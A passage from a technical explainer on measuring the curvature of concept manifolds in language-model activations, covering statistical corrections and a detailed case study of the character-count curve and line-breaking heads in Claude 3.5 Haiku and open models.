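Another remedy, which avoids smoothing, is to split the inputs into two independent halves and compute second differences aₖ and bₖ, one from each half. The errors in the two halves are unrelated, so on average the dot product aₖ·bₖ equals the squared length of the true second difference, which is zero for a straight line with equal steps. If the points are evenly spaced, dividing by h⁴ gives an estimate of κ² without the upward bias. Single estimates can be negative, so it is best to average them along the curve before taking a square root.

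For the weekday ring, about 190 independent excerpts per day would reduce the random error in κ to a tenth of the ring's curvature. This assumes that the spread of 0.65 ring radii that Gupta and colleagues found in web text is equal in both directions of the weekday plane. Using the same excerpts for all seven days reduces the spread to 0.23 radii and the number of excerpts needed to about 24, because the second difference cancels any shift that all the days share.

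### Averaging over contexts

More data reduces random error, but it doesn't undo the effect of averaging over contexts that move the points. Suppose each context rotates the positions along a closed curve by a random angle with standard deviation s. If the angles follow a normal distribution, averaging multiplies the nth harmonic by

exp(−n²s²/2).

The whole curve shrinks, and its ripples shrink fastest. The earlier example was a circle of radius 1 with a ripple of radius 0.3 that goes round three times. Its normalised curvature falls from 1.66 to 1.28 when s = 0.5 radians, which is a little more than half the gap between neighbouring weekdays. The curvature of the real weekday ring should fall much less, because contexts hardly rotate the ring.

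Averaging may remove more of the rippling from the character-count curve. Gurnee and colleagues interpret their classifiers' error of about five characters as a sign of noise in the model's own representation. If all of that error came from misplacement along the curve, the centroids would keep 82 per cent of the amplitude of a ripple 50 characters long, but only 29 per cent for one 20 characters long. The curve for a single text could then be considerably more rippled than the curve through the centroids.

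Even an accurate curve through the averages may describe individual activations poorly. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that centroids can line up in one dimension while the activations around them are widely scattered or fall into several clusters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measured the fit for single tokens by projecting their activations at layer 5 onto a fixed character-count helix. For counts from 20 to 300, the R² was 0.18. Fine-tuning the model to break lines raised it to 0.19. Fine-tuning on the helix itself raised it to 0.34, but that version's line-breaking errors were larger, averaging 7.3 characters compared with 4.6. The centroid curve may still be accurate, since the low fit could come from scatter or from an idealised helix with the wrong shape. But given the low fit, κ for the centroids shouldn't be read as a description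 of where single tokens lie.

Some bends recur across samples but have little to do with the concept's order. Karkada and colleagues found that "May" lies off the circle of months in Gemma 2 2B when the prompt is only the month's name, presumably because the word has another meaning. The distortion fades when the prompt is "The month of the year is May". A displaced point changes three curvature values, its own and those of its two neighbours.

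Years have a similar problem. Gemma 2 2B splits numbers into single digits, so prompts for 1735, 1835 and 1935 produce similar activations. If the last digit adds a circular motion to an otherwise straight timeline, with a period of ten years and a radius equal to the distance h between neighbouring years, the curvature is 0.28/h. This is nearly as large as in the noise example, but more data will not reduce it. The circular motion would show up as peaks at multiples of ten in a plot of similarity against the gap between years.

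### Intervals and null results

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of κ by repeating the measurement on many resampled versions of the data. It should resample whole contexts, keeping all the values of the concept together, and repeat every step from averaging through PCA and smoothing.

A bootstrap interval can't establish that a curve bends, because κ is never negative and so even a noisy straight line gives an interval entirely above zero. The interval also tends to lie too high, because resampling adds noise again to already noisy centroids. For the straight line with an apparent curvature of 0.3/h, the resampled values would centre on about 0.42/h.

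A better test of bending compares the measured curvature with that of a simulated straight line with matched noise. The researcher places as many points on the line as there are real centroids, with the same spacing, and adds the deviations of real activations from their own centroid around each point. Running the complete analysis on many such simulations, including any scaling to unit length, shows how much curvature the method finds when there is none. For days or months, the curve has to close, so a circle with matched noise is the better comparison. Curvature above what the simulated circles produce is evidence of ripples.

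Shuffling the labels tests whether the geometry reflects the concept's order. The mean turning angle is convenient for this test because its average over all orders is 120 degrees for any set of distinct points in any number of dimensions. This is because any three points form a triangle whose angles average 60 degrees, and the turning angle is 180 degrees minus the angle at the middle point. If the days of the week form a regular heptagon in calendar order, their mean turning angle is 51.4 degrees, far below the shuffled average.

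Menger curvature would fail this test completely, because it is 1 at every corner of the heptagon in whatever order the days come.

### What to report with a curvature

The table lists the information a reader needs in order to compare one curvature with another.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Subspace | The layer, the number of values and dimensions, how the researcher chose the subspace, and whether separate data were used |
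| Variance kept | The share for each component, and whether it refers to centroids or single activations |
| Normalisation | Before or after the model's own normalisation, any further scaling, and whether averaging came first |
| Smoothing scale | The penalty or step length, in units of the concept, with κ for at least one smaller and one larger setting |
| Bootstrap interval | What was resampled and which steps were repeated |
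| Straight-line null | The range of κ from straight-line data with matched noise, or from a circle if the concept is cyclic |
| Shuffled-label null | The mean turning angle for the true order and its range over shuffled orders |

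## Comparing distance along the curve with straight-line distance

Comparing distance along a curve with straight-line distance estimates κ indirectly, from distances alone, whereas second differences and fitted curves estimate it from the way the curve turns. On a bent curve, the straight line between two points (the chord) is shorter than the arc between them, and the size of the difference determines κ.

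Take an arc of length s and start from its midpoint. At a distance u along the curve, the direction has turned by about κu. Each small step there advances only cos(κu) ≈ 1 − κ²u²/2 times its own length in the direction of the chord. Adding up the steps over the whole arc gives

chord ≈ s − κ²s³/24,

and squaring this gives

chord² ≈ s² − κ²s⁴/12.

*Total absolute curvature and rigidity of surfaces in Cartan-Hadamard manifolds* (2026) proves the same expansion for curves in any smoothly curved space. On a circle of radius 1, chord² is exactly 2 − 2 cos s = s² − s⁴/12 + s⁶/360 − …, which agrees with the expansion for κ = 1. Keeping only the first two terms and solving for κ gives 0.98 for an arc of one radian, 0.96 for a quarter turn and 0.85 for a half turn.

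Estimates of κ from long arcs are inaccurate, but those from very short arcs are worse. The chord is 4 per cent shorter than the arc at one radian but only 0.04 per cent shorter at 0.1 radians, where a tiny error in either length greatly changes the estimate of κ.

The limit for short arcs is called Haantjes curvature. *A Simple Differential Geometry for Networks and its Generalizations* (2019) gives it as κ² = 24 (arc − chord)/chord³, then drops the factor of 24 for networks, where there is no smooth curve to match. Code written for networks may therefore return a κ about 4.9 times too small.

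Activations supply only separate points, so the arc length must be estimated by adding up the straight steps between neighbouring centroids. These steps are themselves chords, so their sum is shorter than the arc. With m equal steps, the resulting κ² is about 1 − 1/m² times the true value. On the weekday heptagon, two sides and the diagonal across them give κ = 0.87, and dividing κ² by 3/4 restores the correct value of 1. Adding up steps also accumulates noise. Over ten steps, independent errors in the centroids produce about five times as much false curvature as they do in a second difference that uses only the two ends and the middle.

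### Reading curvature from a similarity matrix

For vectors of length 1, chord² equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. The expansion then becomes

cosine similarity ≈ 1 − s²/2 + κ²s⁴/24.

On the unit circle the similarity is cos s, whose series begins 1 − s²/2 + s⁴/24, so κ is again 1.

A similarity matrix lists the similarity between every pair of values, such as every pair of dates. The entries just off the diagonal compare close neighbours. As values get further apart, the similarity first falls at a rate that depends only on the length of the steps between values. Curvature appears in the next term of the expansion, which slows the fall.

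Suppose the curve advances by a length v for each unit of the concept, so that two values Δ apart have s = vΔ. A researcher can fit the squared distances near the diagonal with

chord² ≈ A + v²Δ² − bΔ⁴

and compute κ² = 12b/v⁴. The constant A absorbs noise, because independent errors in the centroids raise the squared distance between any two different points by the same average amount. The diagonal should stay out of the fit, since the distance from a point to itself is zero however noisy the point is. If the vectors have different lengths, it is better to compute the squared distances from dot products than to use cosine similarity, which gives the bending of the rescaled curve.

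### Similarity as a function of concept distance

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* offers a theory of what these distances mean. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley start by defining a feature as a metric space. The space is a single point for a feature that is either present or absent, a tree for a hierarchy, an interval for years and a circle for dates.

The first assumption, the continuous correspondence hypothesis, is that each value z has its own unit vector φ(z) and that φ is continuous. An interval of values then becomes a curve that never crosses itself, and a circle of values becomes a closed loop. The hypothesis allows any amount of stretching and bending.

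The second assumption restricts the stretching by requiring that, for values close together, the cosine similarity of their vectors is g(d²), where d is the distance between the values. The function g is the same everywhere on the manifold, has a continuous second derivative, and satisfies g′(0) < 0, so similarity falls as distance grows.

From these assumptions they prove that any path on the manifold is √(−2g′(0)) times as long as the corresponding path through the concept. For a short step, the straight-line distance (the chord) satisfies chord² = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0)d². Every short step is therefore scaled by the same factor, and so is any longer path made up of short steps. The straight-line distance between distant values need not scale this way. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2021) had proved a related result for similarity matrices in general, including networks and correlations,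 in *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance*.

The theorem concerns length and uses only g′(0). The paper doesn't work out the curvature, but for a smooth curve its assumptions determine that too. The following is a derivation from those assumptions. Keeping one more term gives

chord² ≈ −2g′(0)d² − g″(0)d⁴.

By the theorem, s² = −2g′(0)d², so the right-hand side equals s² − g″(0)s⁴/(4g′(0)²). Comparing this with s² − κ²s⁴/12 gives

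κ² = 3g″(0)/g′(0)².

For the unit circle, g(x) = cos √x, so g′(0) = −1/2, g″(0) = 1/12 and κ = 1. The table applies the formula to other similarity functions.

| Cosine similarity at concept distance d | κ |
|---|---|
| cos d | 1 |
| 0.75 + 0.25 cos d | 2 |
| exp(−d²/2w²), a bell curve of any width w | 1.73 |
| 1/(1 + d²) | 2.45 |
| exp(−d/w) | No finite value |

The second row is a circle of radius 0.5 whose centre lies away from the origin, as happens when all the values share a common component. The result in the third row does not depend on the width w. A narrower bell makes the curve longer but does not bend it more sharply. The harmonic formula also gave 1.73 for a narrow bell curve.

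Because g is the same everywhere, κ must be too. A curve whose curvature varies along its length can't satisfy the second assumption exactly, so a curvature profile also tests the theory. Some variation is likely in practice. Karkada and colleagues found that the curve of years in Wikipedia word embeddings has kinks at the two world wars, which they attribute to the large number of articles about those wars.

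The last row of the table may be the realistic case. Karkada and colleagues found that co-occurrence statistics for months or years fall roughly exponentially with the interval between them. If similarity also falls exponentially, it drops in a nearly straight line near the diagonal instead of starting with a rounded top, so g′(0) is infinite and the theorem no longer applies. The chord between close values then grows as the square root of d. Cutting an interval into n steps gives a total length proportional to √n, so the curve has no finite length. *A Simple Differential Geometry for Complex Networks* (2020) notes that Haantjes curvature is undefined for such a curve. In this case, κ also grew without limit as more dimensions were kept.

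However, the exponential fit doesn't show what happens at short range. For the calendar months, the fit failed on the main diagonal, which compares each month with itself. Karkada and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter for their purposes, because changing the diagonal adds the same amount to the variance of every harmonic and so doesn't change their order. But it changes the ratios between those variances, and therefore the normalised curvature.

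### Tests on colours, dates and years

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley tested their theory on three features: colours, dates and years. The colour and date vectors came from an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single unit vector of 3,072 components. The inputs were questions about an object of a named colour, and dates such as "1st January". The year vectors came from layer 7 activations of GPT-2 small, which they reconstructed with an SAE, as Engels and colleagues had done, and scaled to length 1.

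The estimates of distance along each manifold come from a neighbour graph. Each point is linked to its K nearest points, and the length of each link is the straight-line distance between the two points it joins. The estimated distance between any two points is the length of the shortest route through the graph. K was the smallest value that kept the graph connected, which was 10 for the years.

Ranking the years from 1900 to 1999 by graph distance from the average point for 1900 put them in almost perfect calendar order. The Kendall correlation was 0.97 and the Spearman correlation was above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. This supports the first hypothesis, which requires the right order but not the right spacing.

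The test of the second hypothesis compared graph distances with distances in the concept. The correlation was 0.97 for dates on a circular calendar, but the paper calls the match only weakly plausible for colours on a circle of hues. Both comparisons required first projecting the embeddings onto a few principal components.

The high correlation for dates is poor evidence that arc length matches the calendar better than straight-line distance does, because on a perfect circle even straight-line distances have a correlation of 0.98 with distances around the circle. The plots are more useful because they show that the cosine similarity of dates stopped following the calendar at large distances, which is consistent with the theory.

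Years failed the test on an ordinary calendar scale, where they are equally spaced, because distances between recent years were too large. The researchers then placed each year at log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, and the correlation between graph distance and distance on this scale was 0.99. If the spacing were exactly logarithmic, distances on the calendar scale would still correlate with graph distance at about 0.93, so the improvement matters more than the 0.99 itself.

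The researchers chose the logarithmic scale for years after the linear one had failed, and some scale was bound to work. Whiteley and colleagues show that when a concept has only one coordinate and the similarity is smooth, distance along the curve always matches distance in the concept after some order-preserving rescaling. In one of their examples, they built a curve from the correlations between daily temperatures in 2,211 cities, and position along it rose steadily with latitude. The result for years adds that a simple formula describes the rescaling. Testing whether the model uses these distances requires interventions.

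### Uneven spacing and bending

Years can be unevenly spaced along a straight line. On the logarithmic scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901, and the years after 1970 take up half the total length. A straight line with this spacing would pass both the test of order and the test of spacing, so the correlation of 0.99 is not evidence that the GPT-2 years bend. They do bend, since a plot of their first three principal components shows a winding curve.

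Uneven spacing can still spoil a measurement of bending. If v is the length of curve per year and v″ its second derivative, the expansion around a given year becomes

chord² ≈ v²Δ² + (v v″ − κ²v⁴)Δ⁴/12.

The v″ term is unrelated to curvature, but a fit to Δ⁴ can't separate the two. Suppose the years lie on a circle of radius 1 and each unit of log(2019 − year) covers one radian. The true κ² is 1, but fitting the squared distances against ordinary years gives −1. If v″ is negative, the fit overestimates κ², so a straight line appears curved.

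To correct for uneven spacing, one can first measure position along the curve by adding up the steps between neighbouring centroids, then fit the squared distances against that position instead of the year. Using a smooth formula for the spacing, such as the logarithm, introduces less noise than using the individual steps. Estimators from three neighbouring points and the derivative formula for κ already allow for uneven spacing, so they are a useful check.

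### Shortcuts through the neighbour graph

A neighbour graph can underestimate distances along the curve when the curve passes close to itself. The graph may link two points that are near each other in activation space but far apart along the curve, and shortest routes will then use this link wherever it makes them shorter. A single such link can change many of the distances (*Topological Stability*, 2019). For 100 points evenly spaced along a curve, one very short link between the 25th and the 75th shortens about 43 per cent of all pairwise distances.

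Shortcuts lower the estimated curvature because they bring the arc length closer to the chord. Correct links also lower it at short range. If two points share a link, their graph distance equals the chord, so the estimated κ is zero however much the curve bends between them. Scatter in the activations raises the estimate because a route that zigzags between noisy points is longer than the curve.

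Shortcuts are especially likely for years in models such as Gemma 2 2B, where years with the same last digits have similar activations. Karkada and colleagues found these similarities as bright bands away from the diagonal of the similarity matrix. A graph built from such activations could easily connect years a century apart.

When the concept values are known, the simplest check is to list the links and look for any that join distant values. Another check is to increase K gradually and watch the longest distance in the graph, which drops suddenly when a shortcut appears. Whiteley and colleagues recommend keeping the neighbourhoods just large enough to connect the graph. If outliers make this impossible, they suggest using a fixed cutoff, such as the 5 per cent quantile of the distances, and dropping points outside the largest connected part. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley say they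 often had to remove bad links by hand.

Several methods find shortcuts without labels:

- Saidi, Hickok and Blumberg (2024), in *Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature*, use a curvature that belongs to the links of a graph and is unrelated to κ. It compares the neighbours of one end of a link with the neighbours of the other. Across a shortcut the two groups are far apart, which makes the value more negative. Their method also checks how much each suspicious link distorts distances, and it outperformed other ways of removing links.
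- Cukierski and Foran (2008), in *Using Betweenness Centrality to Identify Manifold Shortcuts*, look for links that carry unusually many shortest routes. This is less suitable for a long curve, where every link near the middle carries many routes anyway.
- Gashler and Martinez (2012) present CycleCut, which removes all shortcuts under certain common conditions and never splits the graph. As the name suggests, it works by cutting cycles, so anyone using it on dates or weekdays has to make sure that it doesn't cut the real loop.

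Measuring κ often doesn't require a graph. If the order of the values is known, adding up the distances between neighbouring centroids estimates the length along the curve without the risk of a shortcut. Modell's later Manifold Probe also doesn't use a graph.

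## A full case: the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku

For most feature manifolds, researchers know something about the shape but little about how the model produces or uses it. The character-count curve is the main exception. Gurnee and colleagues traced it through Claude 3.5 Haiku from the first layers, where attention heads build it, to the late layers, which determine whether the model breaks the line.

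### The line-breaking task

Much of the text that language models train on, such as source code, emails and court rulings, has a fixed maximum line width. To predict where a line will end, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the document's line width and the length of the next word. The input is a list of token numbers, which doesn't give any of these directly.

One test prompt has a line width of 50 characters, and its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and the word "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the correct next token is a newline. Claude gives it a probability of 0.79. In a variant about element 50, "tin" brings the line to only 46, so it fits.

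For larger tests, the researchers removed the newlines from a varied collection of prose and wrapped it again at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Claude predicted the newlines with high probability at every width.

The researchers first made little progress finding the mechanism with probes and interventions alone. Some of their probes targeted a mixture of position and line width, which the model represents separately, and they didn't expect the model to store the line width only on newline tokens. An attribution graph then helped. This is a diagram of which dictionary units excite or inhibit which others on a single prompt, and it showed separate units for the position in the line, the width of the previous line and the distance to the limit.

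### Ten features and 150 centroids

The dictionary of 10 million units came from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers. Ten units responded smoothly to the character count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and the next between about 45 and 65, so two units were active at once for most counts. The ranges were wider at higher counts.

The ten units tile the curve. When Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the activations from these units and averaged them for each count, the result followed the true centroids closely but had mild kinks near the decoder vectors, as one would expect from tiling. Dictionaries of three different sizes contained units with very similar ranges, so a larger dictionary didn't just cut the curve into smaller pieces. Some units did split by line width, however. Three covered roughly the same counts, but one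 responded more strongly on long lines and another responded more strongly near the end of a line.

The curve comes from the 150 centroids at layer 2, one for each count. Six principal components hold 95 per cent of their variance. In the first three components the curve resembles a helix, and in the next three it makes a more complicated twist. Harmonics also describe the curve well, explaining at most 10 per cent less variance than the same number of principal components, even though harmonics do not account for the widening ranges.

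The linear probe with an R² of 0.985 does not capture this shape, but it predicts the count about as precisely as the 150 classifiers together. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the probe's error would be about 5.3 characters, compared with five for the classifiers.

The centroids for different character counts average over different mixtures of line widths, a weakness the study doesn't address. Lines of every width include a count of 10, but only lines wrapped at 150 reach a count of 148. The average line width therefore rises along the curve, and any trace of width in these activations contributes to the curve's shape. The units that split by line width suggest such a trace exists. Wrapping the text only at widths above 150 would remove the problem by giving all 150 counts the same mixture of widths.

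### "High curvature" without a value of κ

Gurnee and colleagues describe the count curve as highly curved, but they publish no value of κ in the main text or appendices. They base this description on indirect signs: the curve needs about six dimensions, its similarity matrices show ringing, and the ringing grows stronger from layer to layer.

The similarities between centroids, between classifier weights and between decoder vectors all show ringing: nearby counts are similar, counts somewhat further apart have negative similarity, and counts further apart still have positive similarity again. The curve must therefore bend, because centred points on a straight line would each have a similarity of exactly 1 or −1 with every other.

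How sharply the curve bends is harder to infer. From layer 0 to layer 3, the peaks in cross-sections of the similarity matrix get narrower and the secondary bands get higher. The appendix equates this with higher curvature, but a narrower peak need not mean a higher κ. The table compares two closed curves, each with three harmonics in six dimensions.

| Amplitudes of the harmonics | Similarity at 30 degrees | Ringing | Normalised curvature | Total turning |
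|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ½, ¼ | 0.76 | No | 1.42 | 1.98 turns |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.46 | Yes | 1.22 | 2.65 turns |

Of the two curves, the one with equal amplitudes has the narrower peak, and only it has ringing. Its total turning is higher, but its normalised curvature is lower. The published evidence therefore supports a large total turning better than it supports a high κ. The 150 centroids would be enough to compute both, but only Anthropic has access to Claude's activations.

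The blurring described earlier limits how fine a bend can be measured, so the curve doesn't have single-character resolution even though there is a centroid for every character count. If the classifiers' whole error of five characters came from misplacement along the curve, averaging would halve the amplitude of a ripple 27 characters long and remove more than 90 per cent of one shorter than about 15. A single bend is half a ripple, so bends spanning fewer than about 13 characters would mostly disappear from the centroids.

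This suggests comparing centroids five characters apart, which cuts the noise 25-fold but weakens a 27-character ripple by only 11 per cent. At high counts the units respond to wider ranges, so the blur is probably larger there and the step should be longer. If part of the five-character error comes from imperfect classifiers, the blur is smaller and finer bends would remain.

### How attention heads compare the count with the line width

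A second curve, on the newline tokens, represents the line width. Dedicated units there respond to the number of characters since the previous newline. Gurnee and colleagues also trained 150 classifiers for the line width. How Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate remains unknown.

Comparing the two quantities is the job of a few attention heads. An attention head multiplies the current token's activation x by a matrix W_Q and each earlier token's activation y by a matrix W_K. The dot product

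(W_Q x) · (W_K y)

determines how much attention the current token pays to the earlier one. The head then copies information from the tokens it attends to into the current token's residual stream.

To see how such a product can detect the end of a line, imagine the count i at angle ωi on one circle and the width k at angle ωk on another. A head can map both circles onto the same plane and turn the count circle by a further angle ωε. The dot product is then proportional to

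cos ω(k − i − ε),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width (as long as the counts take up less than a full turn). If both quantities lay on straight lines through the origin, the matrices could only rescale them. The product would be proportional to i × k, which keeps growing and has no peak near the end of the line.

Claude has heads of this kind, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. In the residual stream, the classifier directions for a count and a width are most similar when the two are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Multiplying the directions by one boundary head's matrices raises the peak to about 1 and shifts it to widths slightly larger than the count. A random head in the same layer produces almost no pattern, so the alignment is specific to the boundary head.

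A cosine near 1 is evidence of good alignment, but it doesn't measure how much of the curve's bending the head uses, since two plain circles in one plane would also reach 1. The ringing remains after the multiplication, so some widths far from the count receive a small positive score. The softmax, which converts scores into attention weights, suppresses these because the weights grow exponentially with the scores.

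### Why one boundary head isn't enough

A single boundary head responds most strongly at one distance from the end of the line and more weakly on either side, so it gives similar outputs at two different distances. One head, for example, responds similarly with 5 and 17 characters remaining, although a ten-character word fits only when 17 remain.

Claude solves this with several boundary heads that have different offsets. They come in sets of about three, in more than one layer. Gurnee and colleagues measured how each head's output in one set changed with the number of characters remaining. Where one head's output was nearly constant, another's was changing. The first head's output changed most between 0 and 10 and between 15 and 20, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15.

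Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, because the head mostly varies how strongly it writes along one direction. Adding the outputs gives a curve in two dimensions, with the values spaced fairly evenly along it. Two components capture 92 per cent of this curve's variance, while six capture 95 per cent of the variance in the character-count curve. The researchers attribute the lower dimension to the smaller range, since they measured at most 40 characters remaining.

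### The decision to break the line

About a third of the way through the model, units that detect the approaching line boundary respond to the number of characters remaining but not to the next word. Later units combine the two. Some become active only if the next word is too long to fit, and raise the probability of a newline. Others become active if the word just fits, and lower that probability.

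The geometry that makes this combination easy is much flatter than the count curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations at about 90 per cent of the model's depth for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages bend only moderately and lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

Suppose the two arrangements were perfectly straight, so that the vector i·u represents i characters remaining and the vector j·w represents a next word of length j, where u and w are perpendicular unit vectors. The activation contains the sum i·u + j·w, whose dot product with u − w is i − j. The word fits when i − j is zero or more, so one flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't, for every combination of lengths. If the arrangements bent strongly, the points with i = j would lie on a bent boundary, and one linear test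 would misclassify some of them.

The researchers fitted a flat boundary to the averages in three dimensions, then tested it on real text. It achieved an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen position before a newline scored higher than a randomly chosen other position 91 per cent of the time. The errors may come partly from using only three dimensions. They also arise because the test assumes the model expected the word that actually followed, which is sometimes wrong.

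Claude doesn't seem to handle line breaks by shifting probability to the newline from every word that is too long. When the researchers removed the newlines from a prompt, the predictions at the same place changed in ways that such a shift would not explain.

### How the heads build the curve

The count curve is already present after the first two layers. Attention heads build most of it, and their outputs affect the count about four times as much as those of the MLP blocks.

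The model computes the character count from the length of each token. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. The average embeddings for tokens of each length from 1 to 14 characters already lie roughly on a circle with an extra oscillation. Three principal components account for 70 per cent of the variance among these averages.

A head in layer 0 estimates the count from how it divides its attention. At the start of a line, it attends only to the last newline. After a certain number of tokens, its attention begins to shift to recent tokens, until it no longer attends to the newline. The head writes one estimate when it attends to the newline, another when it doesn't, and a mixture of the two in between.

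One head, for example, attends to the newline for about the first four tokens, and meanwhile its output promotes counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses counts from 30 to 80. Once it no longer attends to the newline, the line must be at least about eight tokens long, and its output promotes a count of 40. It then corrects for the lengths of the tokens it attends to. Tokens shorter than four characters shift the estimate towards counts from 10 to 35, and longer tokens shift it the other way.

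Mixing two fixed estimates gives points on a straight segment, which is why each layer 0 head writes nearly along a ray. The sum of several heads can still bend. Suppose one head's output grows along a direction u over the first four tokens and then stays constant, while another's then starts to grow along a perpendicular direction v. The sum moves along u, then turns 90 degrees and moves along v. If the two ranges of growth overlap, the corner becomes a smooth bend. Claude's layer 0 heads have staggered ranges, so the curvature comes from straight contributions that grow in sequence.

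Heads in layer 1 repeat the calculation, but they can also use layer 0's estimate. Their outputs are curved because the activations they read already contain a curve. The five main heads of layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from both layers reach 0.97. If the counts were evenly spread, this would reduce the error from about 11 characters to about 7.5. The peaks in the similarity matrix also become narrower in layer 1.

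### Interventions in Claude

To test whether Claude uses the count information it represents, Gurnee and colleagues removed the part of the activations that lies in the count subspace at one early layer. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the count subspace raised the loss considerably when the correct next token was a newline and changed it little otherwise.

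The more precise test changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt. At three neighbouring early layers, the researchers subtracted the centroid for the true count of 42 and added the centroid for another count. They did the same for the previous token, with a count six characters lower, to keep the two tokens consistent. This changed whether Claude broke the line, even when they limited the substitution to the six-dimensional subspace. Both tests also worked for the two-dimensional curve of characters remaining.

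The substitution is good evidence that the six dimensions contain a count the model uses. It is weaker evidence about bending, because moving from one centroid to another changes both the position along the curve and the position in every straight projection of it.

A further experiment tested whether inserted text could disrupt the counting heads. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without changing the line length, disrupted the prediction of a newline. Most of the 180 two-character insertions tested had a moderate effect and left the newline as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and the effect was larger when the insertion drew more attention away from the previous newline.

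### The curve in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for the same curve in seven models with public weights. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, fitted a linear probe at every layer, and applied PCA to the centroids at the layer where the probe worked best.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variance in three components |
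|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

In most of the models, the centroids form a smooth curve ordered by count. SAE units in Llama and Gemma 2 respond to limited ranges of counts, as in Claude. The peaks of the best-matching units are spread over almost the whole line, and projecting the centroids onto the span of these units barely changes the curve.

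Size alone doesn't explain which models can count. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7 per cent of the newlines correctly, while the much smaller Pythia 410M predicted 63.8 per cent. Sinii and Balagansky suspect the difference comes from how much formatted text the models saw in training.

Unlike in Claude, the best layer in the open models was never one of the first two. The probes were also less accurate, with an error of about 20 characters in Llama 3.1 8B, assuming the counts were evenly spread. Three components were usually enough, and in Llama the next three explained less than 1 per cent of the variance. The open models' curves therefore seem to have fewer or weaker ripples than Claude's.

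The last two differences may be connected, because a model that represents the count less precisely benefits less from a curve that separates neighbouring counts. But blur could also produce the same result even if the underlying curve were the same. If activations were misplaced by 20 characters along the curve, averaging would at least halve the amplitude of any ripple shorter than about 107 characters. The real blur is probably smaller, since some of a linear probe's errors have nothing to do with misplacement.

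Using a single line width also makes it impossible to separate the character count from the distance to the end of the line. In text wrapped at 150 characters, a token with a count of 100 always has about 50 characters remaining, so a curve measured from centroids in middle layers may reflect both. The 28 widths used for Claude separate the two much better.

The study's web edition, published by the researchers' company, T-Tech, also reports how fast the curve rotates in its first two components. In Llama, 99 per cent of the steps go in the same direction and a full turn takes about 155 characters. Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B have almost the same period. In GPT-2, only 58 per cent of the steps go in the same direction, so its estimated period of 177 characters is unreliable.

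The period of 155 characters is suspiciously close to the line width of 150, because PCA on any smooth, gradually changing curve tends to produce components that look like slow waves, with lengths set by the range of the data. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* found the same period for Llama and then examined counts up to 300. The curve didn't make a second turn in the three dimensions of the helix, so a repeating helix that fitted individual tokens well for counts from 20 to 150 (R² of 0.69) fitted poorly over the longer range. One turn per 155 characters is best understood as describing the curve over one line of text. Repeating the fit at other line widths would show how much the period depends on line width.

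The helix that the same study uses as an ideal shape has a normalised curvature of about 1.01, barely above a plain circle's value of 1. This is the closest thing to a published curvature for any character-count curve, but it describes an idealised three-dimensional shape. Adding a three-cycle ripple with only 2 per cent of the variance would raise a circle's normalised curvature to 1.39, and the 3 per cent of the variance outside the three main components could include such a ripple.

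Llama also uses the subspace of the centroids. Removing the first three components of that subspace at layer 5 raised the average line-breaking error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing a random three-dimensional subspace had no effect. Removing the three probe directions that define the helix did little at widths up to 150, because the model could still get the count from elsewhere, even though the probes could read it from those directions.

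The training experiments in the same study provide only modest evidence that the bend itself helps. The original Llama model's average error across all widths was 13.5 characters. Training its early layers to place the counts on a helix reduced the error to 7.3, and training them to place the counts evenly on a straight line reduced it to 8.4, so the straight line gave about four-fifths as much improvement. Copying only the improved helix coordinates into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9, so most of the benefit of the helix training must have come from other changes it caused.

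### Counting down in other tasks

The closest match to Claude's boundary heads is in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026). Two of the three also worked on the Claude study, so the paper is more an extension of that study than an independent check. The team asked Llama 3.1 70B to write sentences with a given number of words and a given last word. Three heads in layer 18 read the target length, and their combined output grew as the end of the sentence approached. One head was most active early on, one in the middle and one at the end.

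The same heads work when the prompt doesn't state a length. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model several random strings of equal length and found that it stored the length on the delimiter at the end of each string. Replacing the activations at those delimiters with activations from shorter strings made the model predict a shorter next string, usually by about the right amount.

The geometry resembles Claude's. The lengths stored at the delimiters form one curve, and the current positions form another. For two of the three heads, the curves match best where position equals length. The similarity matrices show ringing. All three heads share one W_K matrix, so the differences in offset between them must come from W_Q. As in the Claude study, the evidence for bending comes from similarity matrices and plots of three components.

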